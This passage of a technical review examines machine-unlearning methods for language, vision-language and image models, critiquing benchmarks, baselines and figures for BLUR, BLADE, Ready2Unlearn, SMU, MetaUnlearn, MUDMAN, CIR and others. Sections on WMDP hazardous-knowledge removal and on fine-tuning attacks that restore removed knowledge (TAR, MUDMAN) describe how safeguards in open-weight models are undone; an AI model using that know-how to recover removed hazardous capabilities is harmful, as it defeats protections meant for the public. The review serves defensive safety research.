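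Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. When the model must forget 10% of the authors, BLUR's utility is 0.55 in its developers' experiment and 0.09 in the re-run, although both used the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and NPO constant. The standard deviation in the re-run is 0.14, which suggests that utility collapsed for some seeds and not for others. No experiment has compared BLUR and OFMU directly, as neither paper tests the other's method and the BLADE experiments omit OFMU.

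Toufikuzzaman and colleagues rank the methods by a harmonic mean of utility and two measures of forgetting. On the 1-billion-parameter model, BLADE scores about 0.80 on every split. PDU, another constrained method, lowers its multiplier as fast as it raises it and scores between 0.69 and 0.80. On a 3-billion-parameter model, PDU is slightly ahead on two of the three splits. The retrained version of the smaller model scores only about 0.66 to 0.68, so the harmonic mean rewards more forgetting than retraining produces. Models trained with BLADE sometimes answer questions about forgotten material with strings of meaningless tokens, which a model that had never seen the material would not do.

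### MUSE, hazardous knowledge and images

On the MUSE news articles, with Llama-2-7B, Reisizadeh and colleagues report that BLUR lowers the forgotten-knowledge score to 29.0, near the retrained model's 33.1, and keeps the retained-knowledge score at 46.7. NPO scores 43.9 and 37.5, but BLUR ran at two and a half times NPO's learning rate, and the researchers found that BLUR did not work well at NPO's rate. NGDiff, which normalises the two gradients, is a fairer comparison because it ran at the same rate as BLUR. It scores 35.7 and 41.8, so BLUR still does better on both measures. On privacy leakage, where zero is ideal, BLUR scores 109.5, as bad as any method they tested.

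The BLUR paper's best evidence concerns hazardous knowledge, because BLUR uses the same two losses as RMU there. On the Zephyr-7B model, RMU leaves 31.2% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and 57.1% on MMLU. BLUR leaves 26.9% and 57.0%, which is closer to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP, with almost no loss of MMLU accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the weights on the losses. RMU gives the retain gradient 1,200 times the weight of the forget gradient, while BLUR gives it 800 times the weight before its projection. Running RMU at 800 would have shown how much the projection adds.

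OFMU's figures on the same benchmark are hard to interpret. Asif and Amiri report 74.6% on MMLU for Zephyr-7B after unlearning, but the unmodified model scores only 58.1% in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments. In OFMU's ablation, the full method's forget quality and utility are 0.38 and 0.54, but the main table gives 0.14 and 0.65 for the same model and task, so the two tables probably use different measures. Removing the penalty or the cosine term lowers forget quality by 0.05 or less, and no version in the ablation changes the order of the loops.

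They also tested OFMU on forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison with the image methods. OFMU's error on the forget set is close to the retrained model's (7.71% against 6.79%), but its retain accuracy is 92.25% against 100%. Its average gap from the retrained model over the four standard measures is 6.2 points. Plain fine-tuning has a gap of 4.2 in the same experiment, and the LTU and LUR papers report gaps below 1 in their own experiments.

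On the Harry Potter books, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report a harmonic mean of 0.818 for BLADE, compared with 0.753 for SimNPO and 0.742 for BLUR. But BLADE trains LoRA adapters, while the other methods update all the weights, mostly with default settings. Without LoRA, BLADE's score falls to 0.459, well below SimNPO and BLUR. That version may have needed different learning rates, but a comparison with a baseline that also used LoRA would still have been fairer. The adapters also save memory. BLADE's peak memory on this task is 19.3 gigabytes, compared with 79.2 for BLUR, though it takes 112 minutes and BLUR takes 96.

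On the news articles, BLADE comes second with a harmonic mean of 0.544, behind PDU's 0.577. Leaving the model unchanged would give about 0.43. BLADE stays between 0.523 and 0.552 when the forget set is four times larger or when four unlearning requests are made in sequence, whereas PDU collapses in both tests. That stability is valuable, but BLADE has not forgotten much. It still scores 0.545 on knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 0.639 for the original model and about 0.32 for the retrained one.

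In the same experiment, BLUR reduces forgotten knowledge to 0.302, but its retained knowledge falls to 0.274, compared with 0.490 for BLADE. Each method loses performance on the objective that has second priority in its formulation.

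## Preparing a model so that later forgetting does less damage

The methods so far start from a model that nobody trained with deletion in mind. A developer can also simulate forgetting before any request arrives and use the results to prepare either the model's weights or the procedure that will later change them. This returns to MAML's original aim of finding weights from which a few gradient steps achieve a lot, except that the steps now cause forgetting. Learning to Unlearn (2024) tests its trial copies during the unlearning run. Preparation does that work earlier, while the developer still has all the data, and aims to make later requests quick to handle.

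### Ready2Unlearn: rehearsing gradient ascent during training

Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ready2Unlearn*, ask the developer to sort the training data into high-risk data, which someone may later want deleted, and low-risk data, such as public datasets. The high-risk data serve as the forget set $D_f$. At each training step, the method takes a trial step of gradient ascent on them and then minimises

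$$-L(\theta'; D_f) + \lambda_1 L(\theta'; D_r) + \lambda_2 L(\theta'; D_c) + \lambda_3 L(\theta; D), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha\nabla L(\theta; D_f),$$

where $L$ is ordinary cross-entropy. The first term rewards a high forget loss after the trial step, so that real forgetting will be fast, and the second protects retained data. The third uses recovery data $D_c$, which resemble the forget set in style. It is meant to steer forgetting towards what is peculiar to the forget set, so that later training on similar data brings less of it back. The last term trains the model for its present job.

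To first order, $L(\theta'; D_f) \approx L(\theta; D_f) + \alpha\lVert\nabla L(\theta; D_f)\rVert^2$. The objective's first term therefore favours weights at which the forget loss is steep. Confident predictions have almost no gradient, so a prepared model is probably less confident about high-risk images. Measuring its accuracy would not detect this.

Duan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and images of tissue, treating each class in turn as the forget set. They ran gradient ascent on that class without any retained data. By the time the prepared model's accuracy on the class had fallen to 50%, models trained in other ways still averaged about 75%. These other ways included halving the loss weight of the high-risk class and dropping that class from the second half of training. Once accuracy on the forget class had fallen to chance, the prepared model also classified the other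 classes much better than a normally trained model did.

The speed result matters less than the retention result, because a developer can make an ordinary model forget faster by using a larger step size. Duan and colleagues used the same step size for every model. They rightly compared retention after equal amounts of forgetting, but only against normal training and not the other alternatives.

To test recovery, they split a collection of company emails into three random parts, fine-tuned language models on the whole collection, made them forget one part, and trained them further on another. The loss on the forgotten emails fell again in every model, but it levelled off higher in the prepared ones. In one example, the prepared model's loss after unlearning was concentrated on a login name and password, as intended, while the unprepared model's was spread more evenly. However, the prepared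 model may have memorised the emails less thoroughly to begin with, which would leave less to recover.

The trial step may contribute little. The experiments on images use a first-order approximation with $\alpha = 0.00001$. In a direction where the retain loss has curvature 100, such a step changes the retain gradient by only a thousandth of the forget gradient. The update then almost follows the gradient of a weighted sum of losses at the current parameters, with coefficients of $-1$ on the forget set, 2 on the retain set and 4 on all the data together. If the forget class makes up a tenth of the combined data, its total coefficient is $4 \times 0.1 - 1 = -0.6$, and the model should never learn the class. Duan and colleagues report normal accuracy on it before unlearning, so their batches presumably contained a larger share of that class. If half the combined batch came from the forget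 class, the total coefficients would be 1 on that class and 4 on the retained data. This is a stronger version of their reweighting baseline, which used 1 and 2, and would have been the natural control.

A simpler alternative is to train on the low-risk data first, save the weights, and add the high-risk data afterwards. The developer could then remove the influence of all the high-risk data by restoring the saved weights, which were trained without it. Every test of Ready2Unlearn deletes exactly the data the model was prepared to forget, so restoring the weights would have provided exact unlearning with only some extra storage. Preparation would be more useful when only part of the high-risk data must be deleted, but these experiments don't cover that case.

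### Stochastic Meta-Unlearning: text-only steps, tested with pictures

To answer questions about pictures, a vision-language model uses a visual encoder to turn the picture into vectors, a projection module to convert these into the format of word embeddings, and a language model, called the backbone, to process them together with the text. Developers would like to unlearn in the backbone alone, so that they can reuse methods for language models and leave the visual parts intact. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail. After text-only unlearning, the backbone often gave wrong answers about the forgotten material when given only text, but the full model answered correctly again when also given the picture.

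A first-order calculation explains why text-only feedback misses this. Let $L^{\text{text}}_f$ and $L^{\text{mm}}_f$ be the forget losses without and with the picture, both set up to fall as the model forgets. A text-only step of size $\alpha$ changes the second by about

$$-\alpha\,\nabla L^{\text{text}}_f \cdot \nabla L^{\text{mm}}_f.$$

If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the text loss falls but the knowledge stays accessible through the picture. Replacing the second gradient with the gradient of the retain loss on pictures shows how much the model's other visual abilities are damaged, which a text-only test also misses.

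Stochastic Meta-Unlearning (SMU) therefore puts the two kinds of data in different loops. The inner loop copies the backbone's trainable weights $\theta$ and takes $K = 4$ unlearning steps with text alone:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\nabla L_{\text{in}}(\theta_k), \qquad \theta_0 = \theta.$$

The method then puts the changed backbone back into the full model, with the visual parts frozen, and computes the outer loss there:

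$$L_{\text{outer}} = \lambda_f L^{\text{mm}}_f(\theta_K) + \lambda_r L^{\text{mm}}_r(\theta_K).$$

Text-only forget and retain losses can be added. The meta-gradient passes back through the frozen visual parts and all four inner steps, and changes the starting weights $\theta$. When a real request arrives, the developer starts from the learned weights, takes a few text-only steps, and reassembles the model. Liu and colleagues use "meta-test" for this last stage, not for the feedback during each update.

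"Stochastic" refers to the simulated requests. For each one, SMU can randomly draw the material to forget, the forget loss for the inner steps, and the way of querying the full model. It averages the outer loss over several such draws to find a starting point that works for many requests, not only one.

#### Results on memes

The experiments use two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and two collections of memes. Hateful Memes labels each meme as hateful or not, and Covid Memes labels each with one of three levels of harm. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to predict the labels, grouped the memes into ten clusters by the meaning of their text, and chose clusters as the forget set. "Forgetting" here means that the model no longer labels those memes correctly.

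The baselines unlearn through the full model with the GradDiff, NPO and RMU losses. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows accuracy with pictures, first on the forgotten memes and then on the retained ones.

| Method | Hateful, Qwen | Hateful, InternVL | Covid, Qwen | Covid, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMU | 20.78% / 72.32% | 18.20% / 83.40% | 2.60% / 80.98% | 8.43% / 69.43% |
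| GradDiff | 0.87% / 31.16% | 64.07% / 60.33% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 8.55% / 23.00% |
| NPO | 64.21% / 52.13% | 73.30% / 67.68% | 7.06% / 34.11% | 8.92% / 23.29% |
| RMU | 70.13% / 65.08% | 77.06% / 74.52% | 2.60% / 19.97% | 10.04% / 27.88% |

SMU separates forgotten memes from retained ones far better than the baselines do. On Covid Memes with InternVL, all four methods forget to a similar degree, but SMU keeps 69.43% accuracy on retained memes, compared with 27.88% for the best baseline. Averaged over both models and both datasets, with and without pictures, SMU's accuracy is 9.16% on forgotten memes, 75.23% on retained ones and 68.45% on the test set.

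SMU still causes collateral loss. In the paper, a fine-tuned model, apparently Qwen, scores 92.61% on retained hateful memes and 80.80% on the test set before unlearning. SMU lowers these scores to 72.32% and 65.20%. The losses on Covid Memes are much smaller, at about four and five points.

The comparison has no retrained model, but the forget scores suggest that SMU lowers accuracy on the forgotten memes too far. Like the retrained model in the aquarium-fish experiment, a model trained without one cluster of memes would learn from the others, and would probably label well over half of the cluster correctly, so NPO's 64.21% may be closer to the target than SMU's 20.78%. With only two labels, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. If nearly all of SMU's outputs are valid labels, reversing its answers on the forgotten memes would be right about 79% of the time.

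#### What the comparison leaves open

The baseline figures for Qwen appear again, almost unchanged, in the paper's appendix as the results of unlearning on the image side of the model, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The InternVL figures don't have this problem, which makes them more reliable evidence.

All three baselines also ran at a single default setting. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) demonstrates the risk of this with another vision-language model. The same pair of methods, trained under identical shared settings, supported opposite conclusions about which was better, and the paper recommends searching for the best settings separately for each method. GradDiff scored zero on everything with Qwen and Covid Memes, probably because the step size was too large rather than because the loss can do no better.

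The four inner steps may also contribute little because, as in BLADE, they are much smaller than the outer update. With a step size of 0.00001 and gradients of length 1, they move the weights a total distance of at most 0.00004, while one outer update at the same rate can move a million trainable weights about 0.01, or 250 times as far. The inner steps also barely change the meta-gradient. Even along a direction with curvature 1,000, they scale it by $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$. SMU's preparation may therefore amount to five epochs of ordinary unlearning on the full model, pictures included, with most of the forgetting done before the "request" arrives. GradDiff is roughly that procedure with a learning rate five times higher and a single epoch. The paper's tables don't include the accuracy of the learned starting point before its text-only steps or the result of running SMU with $K = 0$. Together,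 these two figures would settle the matter.

In transfer tests, Liu and colleagues prepared the model for one cluster and then applied unlearning to another. Accuracy on the new cluster was mostly low, and accuracy on retained data stayed stable, though Qwen kept more of the new cluster on Covid Memes with pictures. A starting point prepared with GradDiff also worked when the later steps used NPO or RMU. These results suggest that the preparation is not tied to one request. However, the two clusters come from the same collection and share the same labels, so unlearning one may already have damaged the other.

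The tests as described provide no evidence that random sampling helps. They prepare the model for one target with one forget loss, which is the fixed case that random sampling was supposed to improve on. Comparing random and fixed preparation on the same new requests would show whether sampling helps.

### MetaUnlearn: a learned loss for forgetting a person from one photograph

A company may have to delete its training photographs long before someone asks to be forgotten. *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image* (De Min, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) considers this case for models that predict facial attributes or age. The person supplies one new photograph, and the model should then behave as if it had never been trained on any of that person's photographs.

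Their method, MetaUnlearn, leaves the classifier's weights alone during preparation and learns a loss function. A small network $h_\phi$ receives the classifier's features and outputs for the supplied photographs $S$, together with the labels and an identity code, and returns a single positive number. Forgetting takes one gradient step on that number:

$$\theta_u = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta h_\phi(f_\theta(S)).$$

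So what is meta-learned is $\phi$, the weights of the loss network. To train it, the developer repeatedly picks random people from the training set, performs the step with one photograph of each, and checks the result on their other photographs. The check compares the average loss on those photographs with the loss on validation images $D_v$, which the classifier never trained on:

$$\big(L(D_f;\theta_u) - L(D_v;\theta_u)\big)^2 + \big(L(D_f;\theta_u) - L(D_v;\theta)\big)^2.$$

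(The full version also scales each loss by one minus the corresponding accuracy.) The developer updates $\phi$ to reduce this quantity and discards $\theta_u$. The method needs no retrained models because it uses unseen images as a substitute.

Both terms treat forgetting as making the model respond to old photographs as if they were new. The second term is needed because the first is also small when the model does equally badly on everything. Without it, the overall score (the tug-of-war measure from the section on entanglement) fell from about 0.96 to 0.08 in one test. Adding a term for retained images prevented forgetting altogether. The retained images in each simulated request are nearly the whole training set, so the loss network could satisfy that term by changing almost nothing.

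The next table shows the classifier's score on photographs of the forgotten people. The score is mean average precision for the celebrity sets, CelebA-HQ and CelebA, and accuracy for MUFAC, a set of family photographs.

| People to forget | Before unlearning | MetaUnlearn | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in CelebA-HQ | 83.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 |
| 50 in CelebA-HQ | 83.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| 5 in CelebA | 81.8 | 81.9 | 79.1 |
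| 10 in CelebA | 83.0 | 82.9 | 80.4 |
| 5 in MUFAC | 99.3 | 98.5 | 70.0 |
| 10 in MUFAC | 99.7 | 91.8 | 76.8 |

In most rows, MetaUnlearn hardly moves the model towards the retrained one. The largest change comes with ten people in MUFAC, where test accuracy also falls by about three points. Its effect on membership inference is clearer. De Min and colleagues measure the share of forgotten images that an attack identifies as training data while wrongly flagging only one unseen image in 10,000. For 50 people in CelebA-HQ, MetaUnlearn lowers this share from 6.10% to 0.04%, while PGU, a projection method without meta-learning, lowers it to 0.41%. For five people in CelebA, PGU does better, with 7.23% against MetaUnlearn's 9.64%.

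Results depend on how closely the supplied photograph resembles the old ones. De Min and colleagues measured the distance between the supplied photograph's feature vector and the average of the person's training photographs, and pooled results from the three best methods. With the closest photographs, the score on the forgotten images was 1.1 points below the retrained model's, so the methods forgot slightly too much. With the most distant ones, it was 2.4 points above. MUFAC is probably hard for the same reason, because its photographs of one person may range from newborn to teenager. A person who asks to be forgotten years later would often supply a photograph that differs from the old ones in this way.

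They also found the familiar pattern that forgetting a person does more damage to retained people with similar features. Those with the closest features lost 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 for those with the most distant.

### Predicting the unlearned weights directly

In *Learning to Unlearn* (unrelated to the 2024 paper of the same name), Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further and train a network to output the unlearned weights themselves. The network takes the current weights, a summary of the whole dataset and a summary of the data to delete. Each summary averages a fixed feature map over the examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter.

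The researchers create training examples by drawing a small sample from the dataset, training a model on it, deleting some of the sample at random, and retraining. The network learns to predict the retrained weights by minimising the mean squared error. After 1,000 simulated requests, a real one needs only one pass through the network. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 11 million examples, this is 422,500 times faster than retraining a logistic regression, with similar accuracy.

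A small neural network on the same data does worse. Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy after unlearning rises only from 0.60 to 0.65 as they enlarge the samples used in preparation, while the retrained model scores 0.74 even on the deleted examples. One of these tests deletes a single example out of 11 million, so leaving the model unchanged would have been almost perfect, and the damage comes from predicting the weights. On another dataset, the unlearned model puts every example into the same class.

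### Do simulated requests resemble real ones?

All four methods rely on rehearsals that are close enough to the real request, and their tests mostly keep them close.

| Method | Simulated request | Request in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ready2Unlearn | One ascent step on the high-risk data | Many ascent steps on the same data |
| SMU | Text-only steps on a cluster of memes | The same cluster, or another from the same collection |
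| MetaUnlearn | Random people, one photograph each | Some of the same people, with new photographs |
| Predicted weights | Random deletions from samples of a few thousand | Random deletions from the full dataset |

MetaUnlearn's preparation simulates forgetting every person in the training set, including anyone who later asks to be forgotten. This is legitimate because the developer has everyone's data at that stage, but it means the method is tested on new photographs, not new people. De Min and colleagues also varied the number of people per request. Preparing for 20 and then forgetting 50 lowered the overall score only from 95.9 to 95.7. An unchanged model scores 94.8, so most of the benefit remained. We can learn little from their other size tests, because MetaUnlearn was within 0.2 points of the unchanged model even when the sizes matched.

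Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) argue in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that we shouldn't expect real deletion requests to be uniformly random. People can coordinate, as when a writers' guild votes to withdraw all its members' novels. They can also react to earlier deletions, as when a model starts to reproduce someone's personal details after an update. Cianfarani and Cohen simulated requesters who pick the most valuable examples, using the Shapley value to measure how much each example contributes to performance. These requests damaged image classifiers clearly more than random ones did. They were designed to do harm, so ordinary requests should be milder, but preparing a model on random deletions gives it no practice with coordinated requests like the guild's.

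SMU's clusters resemble collective requests more closely because they group related material. None of the four methods prepares for a long series of requests that depend on one another. The first deletion changes the weights, so a loss network trained around the old weights, or a starting point that still contains the deleted data, may no longer suit the second deletion.

### The cost of preparation

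If preparation takes time $C$ and shortens each request from $c$ to $c'$, it saves time overall after $C/(c-c')$ requests. Published timings usually give only $c'$. Zhang and colleagues report 0.5 seconds to remove ten images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.6 for RUM, a method that splits the forget set into similar groups, and 1,020.5 for retraining. At their default of 1,000 simulated requests, preparation would need 2,000 training runs. If each run used 3,000 of the 50,000 images and took proportionally less time than retraining, the runs would take about 34 hours, and the method's total time would fall below RUM's only after more than 9,000 requests.

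Ready2Unlearn computes four gradients per training step in its image experiments, instead of the usual one, and its models forgot faster the longer they were prepared, up to all 20 epochs of training. SMU has to store and differentiate through four inner steps for every simulated request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but give no total. However, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes much of the practical burden of unlearning in language models to repeated tuning of the settings, and a prepared model that worked at one known setting would avoid some of that tuning. Preparation also has settings, which the developer must choose before knowing what the request will be.

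The prepared component also raises a privacy problem, because it has learned from data that people may want deleted. Zhang and colleagues point out that their network must itself forget a deleted example. They argue that this will rarely matter because an example in HIGGS has less than a 0.4% chance of appearing in two or more of the samples, but one appearance is enough to influence the network. With 1,000 samples of 1,000 examples each, about 9% of the dataset appears at least once, and with samples of 3,000, about 24% does. MetaUnlearn's loss network was trained using every person in the training set, so a company that deletes the photographs but keeps the network still holds something derived from them.

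## Simulating relearning instead of forgetting

Relearning is the return of forgotten knowledge after further training. It matters most to developers who publish a model's weights, because they can't control what other people train the model on. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested hundreds of small variations on unlearning in language models. Almost all raised the forget loss, but further training usually lowered it again quickly.

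A temporary copy of the model can also be used to simulate relearning instead of forgetting. The copy trains on the forget set until it regains some of the lost knowledge, and the method then updates the real model to make that knowledge harder to regain. Because the copy now provides feedback on the forget set rather than the retained data, retained knowledge must be protected separately.

### Reversing the trial step

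Let $L$ be ordinary cross-entropy on the forget set, which falls as the model relearns. With one trial relearning step, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -L(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta),$$

and for a small $\alpha$ it is approximately $-L(\theta) + \alpha\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$. Lowering $-L(\theta)$ is gradient ascent on the forget set. The squared term penalises a steep loss, so relearning starts slowly. (Ready2Unlearn favours a steep one.)

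The first-order approximation is safer here than in methods that simulate forgetting. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, the full meta-gradient is about $-\nabla L + 2\alpha H\nabla L$, and the first-order version is about $-\nabla L + \alpha H\nabla L$. The first-order version keeps half of the $H\nabla L$ term, as in few-shot learning, because the trial step and the test use the same loss.

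*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a method of this kind, TAR. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard, simulates an attack on a copy, and treats the resulting change in the weights as a constant. Its outer loss raises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, and the paper calls the choice of this loss crucial.

A copy that has relearned can give a better forgetting gradient than the real model. Sondej and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary unlearning switches a circuit off without erasing it, and backpropagation can't find a circuit that is off. Suppose the score of a forgotten answer is $u \times v$, where $v$ stores the answer and $u$ is a gate, and unlearning has pushed the gate from 1 down to 0.1. The gradient of the score with respect to $v$ equals $u$, which is now only 0.1, so further unlearning hardly changes $v$. Relearning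 only has to raise $u$ again to recover the answer. In a copy with the gate back at 1, the gradient for $v$ is ten times larger, and applying it to the real model erases the stored answer.

This is a hypothesis, and it conflicts with another explanation in the same paper. Sondej and colleagues change only the first layer of each feed-forward block, or the gate matrix in networks that have one. They think this works because those weights can switch neurons off, and backpropagation can't update the weights of a neuron that is off, which blocks relearning. But if switching a neuron off blocked relearning, the copy couldn't switch it back on either. Partly closed gates might reconcile the two explanations, but they don't test this in their experiments.

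### How MUDMAN works

MUDMAN stands for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization. Let $\theta$ be the real weights and $\varphi$ the copy's. In each round, the method does the following:

1. It computes the retain gradient at the real weights, adds it to a running average, $a \leftarrow \mu a + (1-\mu)\nabla L_r(\theta)$, and takes a retain step along $a$.
2. It trains the copy a little further on a batch from the forget set.
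3. It computes the unlearning gradient at the copy, $g = \nabla L_f(\varphi)$, and divides it by its length.
4. It sets $g_i$ to zero for every weight where the signs of $g_i$ and $a_i$ differ, and moves the real weights against what remains of $g$.

The method replaces the copy with a fresh one every few rounds, so each copy lasts longer than the one-step copies in LTU and LUR. Sondej and colleagues found that alternating updates to the copy and the real model worked better than running a full inner loop first, and that using several copies worked no better than using one for the same amount of computation.

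The unlearning gradients shrink late in a run, but normalisation keeps forgetting at a steady pace. In one test on the smallest model, the forget loss after relearning was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without it.

To first order, a step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by $-\eta\sum_i g_i a_i$. The mask protects the retained data by removing every negative product from this sum, so each weight's change lowers the retain loss or leaves it unchanged, to the extent that the running average is accurate. Gradient projection, as in LTU, requires only that the sum be nonnegative. Suppose the retain gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the unlearning gradient is $(1, -2)$. Their inner product is 1, so projection changes nothing, but the mask deletes the $-2$. This raises progress on retention from 1 to 3 and lowers progress on forgetting from 5 to 1.

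The mask is weakest at the start of unlearning. The retain gradient is then close to zero and its signs are mostly noise, so the mask blocks about half of the weights more or less at random. It becomes selective once the weights have moved. In the earlier example with a shared and a private weight, forgetting pushes the shared weight $s$ up from zero. As soon as $s$ is positive, its retain gradient $4s$ is positive too, while its forget gradient is still $-1$. The mask then blocks every further push, whereas the plain sum let $s$ drift to 0.25. The private weight gets through about half the time if its retain gradient is pure noise. (If that gradient were exactly zero, the rule as published would block the weight altogether.)

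So the mask responds to damage one step after it happens, whereas simulating a forgetting step can reveal it beforehand. The mask is much simpler, though, and has no trial step size to tune. It also takes no extra memory, since the method has to store a retain gradient anyway.

### Most of the gain comes from the mask

Sondej and colleagues tested three language models, with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was to forget how to write Python code while keeping performance on Wikipedia text. The other was to forget the molecular biology texts in the Pile, a large collection of text, while keeping performance on the rest of it. An automated search tried hundreds of settings for each method. It rejected any that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 and ranked the others by the forget loss after a fixed amount of relearning.

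MUDMAN beat TAR in every case, by 40% according to the abstract, which doesn't specify the measure. But Sondej and colleagues used a simplified TAR, with a single training loop to match their own set-up and without its initial step, which disrupts the model's internal representations. They state this openly, and the simplification is reasonable for comparing the meta-learning parts of the two methods. However, the result doesn't show that MUDMAN beats TAR as published, so their claim to a new state of the art is premature.

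The ablations are more informative about simulated updates. Removing the mask did by far the most harm, and the mask accounts for most of the lead over TAR. Removing the relearning copy or the normalisation hurt results in some of the six combinations of model and task, but in others it made no clear difference or improved them slightly. The paper's conclusion that each component "significantly improves unlearning robustness" is therefore too strong for the copy.

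The error bars don't settle the close cases either. Each bar averages the last 30 valid trials of one search, and by then the search is mostly trying similar settings, so the spread understates how much a repeated search might differ. The runs also used a version of MUDMAN that pulls the copy slightly towards the real model at every step. Sondej and colleagues later dropped this pull as unreliable across datasets.

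The copy clearly helped in a separate test of the 1-billion-parameter model on the WMDP biology questions. (The two smaller models already scored near chance.) Without unlearning, this model scored 43.5% after the relearning stage. Removing any one of the copy, the mask or the normalisation led to a higher score than full MUDMAN did, and the mask again mattered most.

Two further results in the appendix weaken the case for training a copy. First, Sondej and colleagues computed the forgetting gradient once, on the original model, and kept applying it with the mask. This worked about as well as training a copy early in the run, though the stored gradient later went out of date. Second, the copy gave no benefit when they used examples of animal abuse to try to remove a tendency towards cruelty.

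All these scores were measured after the same kind of relearning that the search used to choose the settings, so they may overstate resistance to other kinds. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they used only ordinary fine-tuning, and suggest a harder test in which the further training covers different facts from those in the evaluation.

### The missing biology questions

For the WMDP test, Sondej and colleagues allowed a drop of at most one percentage point on MMLU, but they first removed every question about biology and health. The forget set was text on molecular biology, so the removed questions were the most at risk of collateral loss.

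The MMLU score leaves out biology questions because the forget texts cover molecular biology in general, so some loss of ordinary biology is part of the task. But without those questions, the MMLU score can't show whether a low WMDP score reflects a loss of hazardous knowledge or of first-year biology. An average can hide damage to closely related knowledge, as in the aquarium fish example, and this average excludes that knowledge entirely. MUDMAN may preserve ordinary biology, since its retain set could include some related text, but the experiment gives no evidence either way.

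### The follow-up drops the copy

Three months later, Sondej and Yang (2025) dropped meta-learning in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, so CIR doesn't train a copy of the model. It keeps MUDMAN's fixed update length but replaces the mask on individual weights with a filter on representations.

Sondej and Yang explain the change with a small experiment. When a 1-billion-parameter model unlearns that the capital of France is Paris, the weight update has a cosine similarity of 84% with the update for unlearning that the capital of Spain is Madrid. They used a third fact, about Rome, to predict which weights would damage the Madrid fact when updated. Masking single weights missed much of the damage because the exact weights differ from fact to fact. The damage runs along whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, since a weight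 update is a sum of products of a layer's input activations and its output gradients. Masking whole rows and columns cut the damage to the Madrid fact from 33% to 5% of the forgetting that carried over to a paraphrase of the Paris fact.

CIR also uses principal component analysis to find the most common directions in a layer's activations and output gradients, and removes them before computing the update. The remainder is more specific to the facts the model should forget.

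Sondej and Yang also argue that collateral loss and relearning have a common cause. If a model forgets a dangerous fact because its general representation of viruses is damaged, training on ordinary biology text will repair that representation and bring the fact back. Across 50 runs on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, forgetting achieved before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived further training, but most of the forgetting achieved after that point did not. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error on such runs, so it may not carry over to other models. The pattern is still a good reason to avoid damage rather than repair it afterward.

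On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they report that CIR lowers post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on the WMDP biology questions, and 30 times as much on the cybersecurity questions. These ratios are large partly because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. The baselines didn't include MUDMAN or TAR, so the comparison can't show what is lost by dropping the copy. The retain set for the biology task was ordinary biology text, which is much closer to the forget set than most of the Pile is. But the stopping rule used the loss on Wikipedia text, so the main damage figure again concerns knowledge far from the forget set.

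Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, use a small adapter as a lighter version of the copy. They briefly train it to bring out the unwanted behaviour, compute the unlearning update with it active, and then discard it. Leaving out the adapter made no difference on the two WMDP tasks, but it reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% when the model had to forget facts about real people, sycophancy or animal abuse. They explain that harmful tendencies are mostly hidden in the original model and must be brought out before a gradient can target them, while the model shows its WMDP knowledge without the adapter.

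That is a sensible explanation, but MUDMAN's experiments showed the reverse pattern, with a clear benefit on WMDP and none on animal abuse. The two papers use different models, measures and unlearning updates. It isn't yet clear from their results when a relearning copy is worth having.

RepSelect also shows that a method can use the curvature of the retain loss without any trial step. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the version that its designers now recommend approximates the update

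$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,\nabla_W L\,\Sigma_a^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of the layer's inputs and output gradients on retained data. Together they stand in for the curvature of the retain loss, so this is the inverse-curvature step that a simulated forgetting step only roughly imitates. The recommended version did better than the original in follow-up ablations, though the main experiments used the original.

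### Meta-unlearning: making relearning destructive

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, use the copy to try to train an image generator that behaves normally after unlearning but loses related benign knowledge when someone trains it on the removed concept. Their method uses entanglement, which the other methods try to limit, to deter relearning.

Let $L_{\text{rel}}$ be the generator's usual training loss on images of the removed concept and $L_r$ the same loss on retained images. The meta-objective is

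$$\min_\theta\; -L_{\text{rel}}(\theta') - \zeta\,\big[L_r(\theta') - L_r(\theta)\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \tau\nabla L_{\text{rel}}(\theta),$$

and Gao and colleagues add it to an ordinary unlearning loss. It rewards a copy that still draws the removed concept badly after a relearning step, and that has become worse at retained images because of the step. To first order in $\tau$, the objective is

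$$-L_{\text{rel}} + \tau\lVert\nabla L_{\text{rel}}\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_{\text{rel}}\cdot\nabla L_r.$$

As before, the squared term slows relearning. The gradient product pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so lowering the relearning loss raises the retain loss.

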